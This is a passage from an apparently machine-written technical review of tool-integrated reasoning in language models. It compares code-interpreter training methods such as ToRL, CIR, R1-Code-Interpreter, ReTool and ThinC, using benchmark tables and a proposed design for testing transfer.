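The left side has units of pressure, and chemists normally give such a constant for pressures in atmospheres. One atmosphere is 760 torr, so the 0.060 on the right side should be 45.6 torr. The model solved the wrong equation correctly and got 37.2 torr. With the units converted, the reaction runs in the opposite direction and the answer is about 265 torr. The model then put its result back into the same equation, got 0.060 again, and wrote that this confirmed the solution. It had learned to solve an equation with code and check the result, but neither step could reveal that the equation was set up with the wrong units.

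### Uneven gains in ReasonZoo

Zhao and colleagues tested two other models trained on mathematics with code, ToRL and CIR, on all nine ReasonZoo categories. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered in text only. The figures are percentages.

| Category | Starting model | ToRL | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number calculation | 13.9 | 41.6 | 45.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 2.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
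| Puzzles | 1.6 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Ciphers and codes | 2.7 | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| Boolean logic | 2.6 | 49.8 | 48.1 |
| Everyday logic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Operations research | 10.0 | 27.0 | 23.0 |
| Physics | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Formal language | 6.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Average | 4.8 | 18.7 | 16.9 |

The models gained most in Boolean logic and number calculation, where the question often states what to compute. They gained almost nothing in physics, grammar problems and clue puzzles, where they first have to set up forces, derivations or a long list of constraints. One explanation is that the habit of running code carried over but the skill of formulating these problems did not.

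The answer format could also explain much of the pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 2% on grade-school mathematics despite being a mathematics model, which suggests that many of its answers were unfinished or that the grader couldn't read them. Training may have taught the two models to finish and to state a single value clearly, but not to give a list of true statements or a table of who did what. ToRL scored 48.6% on TheoremQA in the mathematics-only study, so its 3% in ReasonZoo physics can't mean it knows almost no science. Regrading the responses by hand would show how much of the pattern comes from format.

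The low scores also make small changes hard to detect. In physics, the three models solved 4, 3 and 4 of 100 problems. On the 441 grammar problems, ToRL solved about 13 more than the starting model, a difference with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +7 percentage points. ReasonZoo doesn't include a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained in text only, so even the large gain in Boolean logic can't be attributed to code.

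### Training on many kinds of task

A model can also practise formulating many kinds of problem. Chen and colleagues, the group behind *R1-Code-Interpreter*, collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks and randomly chose 107 for training and 37 for testing. They first had Qwen2.5 models imitate 6,500 correct solutions by GPT-4o, many of which switch between text and code or revise a program. Reinforcement learning followed. These are the 14B model's average accuracies on the test tasks, in per cent, by the collection the tasks came from:

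| Version | SymBench (7 tasks) | BIG-Bench Hard (7) | Reasoning Gym (23) | All 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, untrained | 22.3 | 80.4 | 39.6 | 44.1 |
| With interpreter, untrained | 33.7 | 70.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.0 | 77.3 | 56.1 | 60.1 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, all problems mixed | 59.4 | 79.7 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, in stages | 65.6 | 86.5 | 70.1 | 72.4 |

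The final model slightly outscored GPT-4o using its own interpreter (70.9%), although GPT-4o had written the demonstrations. More than half of the 28-point gain came from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations barely improved the model, but it produced large gains in the mathematics-only study, perhaps because that study's training problems were more alike.

The order of the problems made a large difference. On a single task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by as much as 27.4 points, but on all 107 tasks mixed together it added only 3.3. Many problems were so easy or so hard that all attempts at them earned the same reward. The researchers therefore had the model answer each training problem 20 times, using text, code and combinations of the two, and calculated

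$$\Pi = 4p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers. $\Pi$ is 1 when half the answers are right and 0 when all or none are. Training started with the quarter of the problems that had the highest values and added the other quarters in three more stages. Ordering the problems by difficulty instead gave 66.4%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the first version of *R1-Code-Interpreter*, rewarded only correct answers, had no stages and reached 64.1%. The 2026 version also allows more tool calls and adds small rewards for format and brevity, but without the stages it scored 63.6%, so those changes don't explain the improvement.

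The trained model can recover from a timeout as well as a crash. In one printed response, it has to restack blocks into a given arrangement. Its first search runs past the 60-second limit, so it switches to a more efficient algorithm. It then writes a third program to check the proposed moves against the rules. Reinforcement learning made such self-checks more common.

The 37 test tasks are new to the model, but they come from the same three collections as the training tasks and share their general format. For a harder test, the researchers trained a model on only SymBench and Reasoning Gym and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard. It scored close to the original model, which was trained on all three collections. This is limited evidence that tool use carries over, because the untrained model already scored about 80% on BIG-Bench Hard using only text. The original 14B model also scored 50.2% on GPQA,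 compared with 40.1% for an untrained text-only model.

As a partial control, the researchers trained one copy of the 7B model on the same number of GPT-4o solutions written only in text, and another on solutions written only as code. Both improved less than the copy that could combine text and code over several turns, especially on the test tasks. This suggests that the interpreter helped, but the comparison covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning that produced the final scores.

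### The starting model

Chen and colleagues also started from DeepSeek models trained for long written reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7B DeepSeek model scored 53.1% on the test tasks, and the ordinary Qwen model scored 57.0%. In the first version of the paper, they suggest that too much training in written reasoning can damage a model's coding ability. But before fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model was already 12.8 points behind when both models had to answer in code, so fine-tuning narrowed the gap.

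*ReTool* found the opposite at a larger size. It scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 when it started from a 32B DeepSeek reasoning model and 67.0% when it started from the ordinary Qwen model. Whether a strong written reasoner is a good starting point may therefore depend on the size of the model, the tasks and how well the model could already write code.

Demonstrations can also help one model and harm another. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite *ReTool*'s training solutions to include more checking, revising of failed attempts, splitting into subproblems and working backwards from the goal. After reinforcement learning, the average score on three mathematics tests was:

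| Starting model | Original solutions | Rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 65.6 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B already showed most of these habits in at least 96% of its responses to another set of problems, so the rewritten solutions could add little and may have disrupted its reasoning. Training on either set of solutions made its responses much shorter, and after training on the rewritten ones it used words such as "wait" and "check" less often. When the researchers started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, the rewritten solutions raised the average after supervised fine-tuning. All these tests were on mathematics, so they don't show whether the habits carry over to other subjects.

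### Making code the main medium of reasoning

Models that mix prose and code can copy a wrong value from the prose into a program. Hwang and colleagues try to prevent this with a method called Thinking in Code, or ThinC. The model writes a short plan in prose and then only code, apart from comments inside the programs. Each program builds on the outputs of the earlier ones, and the answer comes from the last output.

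The researchers collected 12,200 solutions in this style from the larger Qwen3.5-27B and trained small Qwen3 models to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. After imitation alone, the 4B model averaged 48.1% on five sets of competition problems, down from the original model's 65.0% in text. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 78.1%, above the 75.2% that the far larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored in text.

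The fairest comparison is with ASTER-4B, which started from the same model and had similar training but mixes prose and code. ASTER-4B scored 73.8%. ThinC scored higher on all five sets, though by only about a point on some, and made about half as many tool calls.

Hwang and colleagues measured how often models still reached the correct answer when their first programs all crashed. ThinC did so in 64% to 69% of responses after one, two or three crashes, 54.5% after four and 33.3% after five. ASTER's rate fell from 52.1% after one crash to 18.5% after five, and rStar2-Agent-14B's fell from 39.1% to zero. ThinC's imitation examples contained no crashes, so much of its ability to recover must have come from reinforcement learning. The figures for four and five crashes are less certain, because probably few responses start that badly. The models also crash on different problems, so the comparison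 between them isn't exact.

In 99.2% of ThinC's responses, the final answer appeared in a program's output. The model therefore rarely overrides its programs in the way Qwen3-32B overrode its own on the rod question. But ThinC would do nothing to correct the spring length in Qwen3-32B's program.

A printed solution shows how much the answer depends on the plan. The problem is to count the integers up to 100 that equal $a+b+ab$ for two different positive integers $a$ and $b$. The plan rewrites the expression as $(a+1)(b+1)-1$. Five programs then count the values, recount them in the new form and list those that are missing. They find 70, which is correct because 74 of the numbers up to 101 are composite, and four of these (4, 9, 25 and 49) are not a product of two different numbers above 1. If the model had overlooked the word "different", all five programs could have agreed on 74. Hwang and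 colleagues tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics, so it isn't known whether this format helps or hurts on problems that are harder to formulate.

### What a convincing transfer test needs

Each of these studies tests only part of what matters for transfer:

| Study or model | New kinds of problem | New tool | Text-only copy with the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
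| *ReTool* | Some, in GPQA | Unclear | For competition mathematics |
| Mathematics-only study | Yes | No | No |
| ToRL and CIR on ReasonZoo | Yes | No | No |
| *R1-Code-Interpreter* | Yes | No | For supervised fine-tuning only |
| ThinC | No | No | No |

*ReTool* also applies its method to web search and reports good results, but it doesn't say whether that model was trained with the search tool. If it was, the result shows that the training method works with a second tool, not that skill with one tool carries over to another.

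A convincing test would start with two copies of one model. Both would train on the same problems, with the same reward and a similar amount of computing, but only one would have the interpreter. The researchers would then test both copies under four conditions:

| | Familiar tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar kind of problem** | Confirms that the training worked | Tests whether the model can learn a tool from its description and replies |
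| **New kind of problem** | Tests formulation and the choice between code and text | Tests all of these skills together |

The condition that combines a new problem with a new tool is necessary because a model that can handle each separately may still fail when it faces both. A model that is working out what a tool's replies mean may be less likely to notice that it has misread the question. Lv and colleagues came closest to this condition with their test on medical facilities, but the questions still required similar chains of look-ups.

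In each condition, the effect of training with code is the code-trained copy's score minus the text-trained copy's. The researchers should also test the code-trained copy without its tool. If it keeps most of its gain, training improved its reasoning in general, and if it loses the gain, it depends on running programs. They should give the text-trained copy the new tool too, with the same descriptions, because a capable model might manage to use it without any training in tool use.

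Testing whether tool use carries over requires problems with rules invented after the model was trained, since a random split of existing tasks can put similar tasks in both the training and test sets. Some problems should be easier to solve in prose than with code. Otherwise, a model that always writes code would seem to have learned when code is useful. The untrained model used for comparison should also see a few examples of the answer format, so that learning the format doesn't count as transfer.

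The test needs many problems. If both copies score near 50% and we treat their results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their scores is about ±14 percentage points with 100 problems. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 770 problems.

Final answers alone would still not show which skills carried over. On a sample of problems, graders could compare each program with an expert's formulation, as Song and colleagues did for simulation files. They could also insert a crash to see whether the model recovers, or replace the model's program with a correct one to see whether the model uses the output. If accuracy on new problems rises sharply when the model receives a correct program, formulation is the skill that failed to carry over.
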